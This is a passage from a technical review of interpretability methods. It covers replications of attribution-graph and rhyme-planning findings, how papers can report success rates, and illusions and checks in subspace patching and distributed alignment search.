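Researchers have since tested some of these findings on larger samples. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude answered "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" through an intermediate step, Texas. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, wrote 100 similar questions and used a language model to group the features in each graph, which can take a person one or two hours. In graphs of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, their method found the intermediate state or country for 97 of the questions. Suppressing the features for that state or country made the correct answer less likely.

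This is good evidence that the Dallas example wasn't a fluke. But the success rate depends heavily on the prompts, which were all of a type already known to work. Patel and colleagues then made graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia text, had a language model pick the ten most promising, and found two of those interesting. Nobody reviewed the other 990, so these results don't give a success rate for Wikipedia text, but readers can see how much searching went into the two examples.

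The evidence on rhymes is more mixed. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, notes that Lindsey and colleagues also tested a random sample of 25 poems. When they injected the features for a different planned word, the line ended in that word 70% of the time. This is much better evidence than the rabbit example alone, though it still concerns only one model.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) objected that the original evidence consisted of a few persuasive examples from a closed model. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 1,050 opening lines in ten rhyme families and tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another, and added the difference at the end of the opening line. This usually changed the rhyme of the next line, and also the words leading up to it. They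 concluded that this kind of planning is universal in models with at least a billion parameters.

But other tests of small models found no evidence of planning. Given the carrot line, Gemma 2 2B wrote a line ending in "habit", but *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found no sign that the model had planned the word. Jacopin tested four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters and could not find a plan at the line break. In one experiment, he replaced the model's entire state at the line break with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. He calls this a boundary condition on the original finding, not a refutation.

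These results may be compatible. Maar and colleagues found their consistent effects at the last word of the opening line, while Jacopin intervened at the line break after it. A change at the last word could alter which sound the model later tries to match, even if the model hasn't yet chosen a rhyme word. Model size probably matters too. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained classifiers to predict the rhyme word from a model's activations, using 1,200 couplets. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, only the largest model showed clear signs of a plan at the line break. The rabbit example therefore seems to be a real finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku that doesn't generalize well to small models.

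### Reporting that lets readers estimate a success rate

If a paper shows only selected successes, readers can't tell how often its method works. Suppose one team draws 40 prompts at random and explains 10 of them. Its success rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 40%. That is imprecise, but it rules out both a method that nearly always works and one that hardly ever does. With 160 prompts and the same rate, the interval would narrow to about 19% to 32%. Another team publishes ten excellent explanations without saying how many prompts it tried. Its success rate could be 83%, if it tried 12 prompts, or 2.5%, if it tried 400.

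The most useful addition to a paper is therefore a random sample, shown next to the chosen examples and judged by the same standard. If that takes too much work, researchers can at least report how many attempts they made and what they counted as a success. Even a plain warning helps. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, tests its graphs on 86 targets and states that they come from its case studies and "are not an independent sample".

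Random sampling did not expose the BERT illusion, however, because Bolukbasi and colleagues had already chosen their neurons at random. They had to compare several text collections to see that the patterns changed, and test random directions to see that neurons weren't special. Controls like these often take little compute. Researchers can shuffle the labels or randomise part of a network without training anything new, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several such controls need only one run of the model.

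Researchers can also write down their predictions before testing them. Lindsey and colleagues did part of this by fixing their labels first, but they did not formally register their hypotheses or compare them blind. A stricter version would also specify the prompts, the size of the intervention and the result that would count as a failure. Researchers could still explore freely, but they would then test the finished hypothesis on prompts they had not yet looked at.

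## Testing an explanation by changing activations

Patching can also make a false explanation look right, especially when an algorithm searches for the most effective patch. The search may well find a pathway that produces the predicted answer but that the network never uses on ordinary inputs.

### Patching one direction

Whole-state patching, which replaces the entire activation at a chosen place, can show that an MLP layer matters but not which feature in it does. Subspace patching replaces only one or a few directions. Suppose a part of the network has activation **a** on prompt A and **b** on prompt B, and **v** is a direction of length one. Patching from A into B along **v** gives

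**b** + (**v** · **a** − **v** · **b**) **v**.

The result has prompt A's value along **v** and is otherwise the same as on prompt B.

The researcher still has to find **v**. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and others introduced in 2023, finds it by optimisation. DAS starts with a random direction, patches along it for many pairs of prompts, and adjusts it step by step to make the desired answer more probable. The network's weights stay fixed. DAS selects a direction only by its effect on the output, so it can return one that produces the desired answer for the wrong reason.

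### How a patch can open an unused route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen. A patch along **v** can work only if the two prompts differ along **v**, so that there is something to swap, and a change along **v** can affect the output. These two properties can come from two unrelated directions instead of a single meaningful one.

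Let **d** be a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but cannot affect the output. Let **m** be a dormant direction, which can affect the output but normally stays still. If they are at right angles and **v** = (**d** + **m**)/√2, the patch adds

½ (**d** · **a** − **d** · **b**)(**d** + **m**)

to the activation. The change along **d** does nothing. But the patch has also moved the activation along **m**, by half the amount that the prompts differed along **d**, and this does change the output. Patching along **d** or **m** alone would have had no effect.

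Their toy network has one input *x*, three hidden units and one output. The weights into the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and the weights out of them are (0, 2, 1), so the hidden state is (*x*, 0, *x*) and the output is *x*. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal.

Suppose we run the network on *x* = 1 and patch in the state from *x*′ = 5 along (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), which differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The patched state is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We would expect this result if the first two units carried *x*. But the third unit, which normally carries *x*, still holds 1, and the whole change in output came from the second unit, which is zero on every input the network can receive.

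### A learned direction in GPT-2 Small

In the IOI circuit, the MLP in layer 8 is a natural place to look for this illusion. It lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the position of the repeated name, and the name mover heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little. Its 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation are disconnected and cannot affect anything later.

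Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in this MLP that made the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the other order. They found another in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference, which measures the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

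| Place | Learned direction | Disconnected part removed | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, the learned direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part. Patching the whole activation, which contains everything the layer has to pass on, slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. In the residual stream all three patches worked. (No direction there is disconnected from everything later, so the team removed the part that the three main name mover heads cannot pick up.)

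Overfitting is not a good explanation, because the test prompts used names, objects, places and a sentence template that were absent from the training prompts. As a negative control, the team replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, and DAS found a direction with an even larger effect. The direction therefore seems to depend on where the layer is in the network rather than on what it has learned. Makelov and colleagues expect to find similar directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating parts.

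They found the same pattern with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Intervening along a learned direction could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, but not after they removed the direction's disconnected part. They also showed that a closely related intervention on one direction has nearly the same effect as ROME, a method that edits a fact by slightly changing one layer's weights. This may explain why Hase and others could edit facts in layers that apparently did not store them, and it means a successful edit does not show where a fact is stored.

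### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in many directions, including some that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction may have a disconnected part. They agree that the MLP result will be common but consider it an ordinary fact about the geometry of representations.

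They support this with the toy network, where Makelov and colleagues accept the third unit, (0, 0, 1), as the true carrier of the signal. Removing the part of this direction that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the accepted direction too.

The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining vector short. The patching formula assumes a vector of length one, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale, and they say this makes the problem worse, but the calculation shows the opposite. The rescaled test still cannot distinguish the two directions, because the illusory direction becomes the same vector once its disconnected part is removed, and so also gives 5. In a network with a single output number, only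 one direction can affect the output, so removing the disconnected part always leaves that direction. The test can distinguish more directions in GPT-2's MLP, which has 768 outputs.

Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction in the toy example is artificial. Rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer turns the illusory direction into the one that carries *x*, and the other two into a disconnected and a dormant direction. But they argue that the same rotation in a transformer would mix the activations of an MLP with those of the residual stream. They consider the boundaries between attention heads and MLP layers meaningful because these components seem to have different functions.

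Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction flipped the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, against 74.8% for the residual stream direction. They got similar results themselves, about 4% and 70%, and interpret the low MLP rate as a failure to find any structure. They distrust the logit difference because it would fall by about 50% if the correct name's probability fell from 50.5% to 50.25%.

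What happened here was very different from that example. GPT-2 Small normally favours the right name by odds of about 27 to 1, and a reduction of 46.7% lowers this to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that a single part should rarely flip the answer alone, because four heads write the position signal and three others are its main readers. This seems a fair defence of the metric, but a researcher who had required flipped answers would not have been misled by this direction.

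The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. The team trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so DAS could succeed with any direction that produced the other prompt's answer. Such a direction might not work for any other fact, and Wu and colleagues would not have expected it to explain anything.

The two groups agree on most of the facts about IOI, including that the MLP contributes little in ordinary runs and that the position signal is in the residual stream, but they disagree about what the MLP direction represents. The layer may contain two directions that both carry the signal and normally cancel out, and the patch may disturb only one of them. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they think it unlikely, partly because the effect persists when the weights are random and partly because almost every MLP between two communicating parts would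 need such a pair. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as interesting hidden structure. The evidence is against the claim that GPT-2 normally uses this direction to do the task.

### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that three common kinds of intervention, including DAS, push activations away from the values that occur naturally. Geometry makes this hard to avoid. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc.

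Such a departure is harmless if it has no effect on later layers. It is harmful, or "pernicious", if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small network with two classes, A and B, and added the average difference between them to a class B activation. The network's answer changed to A, as intended, but only because the patch activated a unit that is zero for every natural example of either class. In an extended version, the same patch gave A in some contexts and a third class, C, in others. A researcher who tested only the first kind of context would have missed the change to C.

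Whether a departure is harmful also depends on the claim. Using a hidden pathway may not matter to an engineer who only wants to control the output, but it matters to someone describing the network's normal mechanism. Grant and colleagues added a training term that pulls patched activations towards natural ones. In one DAS experiment on a language model, this reduced the departures without reducing accuracy. But smaller departures can still activate hidden pathways, and the researchers had no general method for identifying which departures are harmful.

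### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful patches work for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to the language models GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit activates only above a threshold that no benchmark prompt reaches, so the models' normal answers stay the same. Switching the pathways off shows whether a patch depended on them.

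One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When DAS was trained on models whose planted pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of its successes on this task got most of their effect from those pathways. On subject–verb agreement, the share was at most about 7% in GPT-2 Small but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. DAS could have used the model's own mechanism in these cases, but the planted one was often easier to exploit.

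On the pronoun task, two standard measures of how far a patched activation is from natural ones did worse than guessing at detecting patches that succeeded through a planted pathway. These patches tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen had more success with a test that forced later neurons to stay within the range they show in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway drove individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version did better in most of these cases, but not reliably.

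The results for unmodified models are much more reassuring. With standard interventions, including ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was a test in which Liu and Chen barred DAS from the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, and about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement relied heavily on such neurons. These successes are only suspected to be misleading, because nobody knows the true mechanism and later layers may compensate when a researcher restricts their neurons.

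The planted pathways show what DAS does when a shortcut exists, but not how often one exists. The low figures for unmodified models may also be too low, because the criterion behind them can miss wrong-mechanism successes when neurons stay within their normal range. In the modified models, it caught at most 2.6% of those cases, compared with 80% to 94% when neurons left that range.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

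DAS often produces a larger effect than whole-state patching at the same place. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) traced most of the excess to the training objective. Researchers have tended to take the larger effect as a sign that DAS isolated the feature more cleanly.

Let **Δ** be the difference between the two activations, and let **w** be the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to small changes in each direction. To a first approximation, patching along a direction **v** has the effect (**w** · **v**)(**v** · **Δ**). If the activation is split into perpendicular directions, these effects add up to **w** · **Δ**, the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if the other directions combined move the output the opposite way.

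For example, let **Δ** = (1, 0) and **w** = (1, 1). The whole patch has an effect of 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between the two vectors has an effect of 1.207, and patching only along the direction perpendicular to that has an effect of −0.207. If **w** is (0, 1) instead, the whole patch has no effect but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, which is the illusion Makelov and colleagues described.

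Cross-entropy, the usual training objective for DAS, keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer, so DAS tends to find directions that leave out whatever lowers that probability. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this across fourteen models at the last activation before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the entire input. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. When they started from the same random directions but trained DAS to match the effect instead, the median difference from it was 3.0%.

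Inside six smaller models, DAS trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the whole input. Training DAS to match the effect of whole-state patching again removed most of the excess.

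DAS searches a very large set of directions and returns one chosen for its effect, so the size of that effect is partly a result of the search. This is cherry-picking by an algorithm, even if researchers discard no unfavourable results.

But a direction isn't necessarily illusory because it has a larger effect than patching the whole state. The residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted also has a larger effect (140.7% versus 123.6%). An equal effect doesn't prove that a direction is genuine either, since the illusory direction and the whole-state patch both give exactly 5 in the toy network.

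### Checks in order of use

Researchers can start with whole-state patching, which needs no training and takes only a few runs of the model. If patching the whole state at a location has no effect, an effect from a learned direction there is not evidence that the network uses that location. This check can miss a feature whose effect is canceled by another feature, or one that matters only in combination with another location, so Tanyel and Ayvaz also patch pairs of locations.

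Makelov and colleagues recommend training DAS in the residual stream, because everything a layer adds at a given position passes through it. This makes their illusion less likely but doesn't rule out other hidden pathways, since all of Liu and Chen's suspicious cases in Qwen2.5-7B were in the residual stream. Training DAS to match the whole-state effect avoids rewarding directions with larger effects, but it can still select a direction that produces an effect of the right size through the wrong pathway.

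Researchers should then test the direction on new names and wordings. This can show that a direction fits only its training examples, but the illusory IOI direction passed this test. Researchers should also report both the change in the logit difference and the share of flipped answers, alongside the same figures for patching the whole state. The share of flipped answers can miss a patch that shifts the logit difference without changing the answer. If both patches flip every answer, it also can't show whether patching the direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state.

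If the direction still looks good, researchers can remove its disconnected part and repeat the experiment, or replace the layer's weights with random ones and train a new direction. The first test works best in an MLP layer, where they can identify the disconnected part with simple algebra. In the residual stream, they have to decide which later heads matter and may choose wrongly. Finding a direction with random weights shows that DAS can succeed without learned structure in that layer, but the trained layer may still contain some.

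The last check is to follow the patch through the later layers by restricting neurons to their normal range and holding attention at its original values. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that holding attention fixed removed 58% of the total excess inside the smaller models. However, many genuine mechanisms also use attention, so losing the effect doesn't by itself show that a direction is illusory. Liu and Chen's test covers only MLP neurons at the final position and mostly misses pathways in which every neuron looks normal but the combination is unusual.
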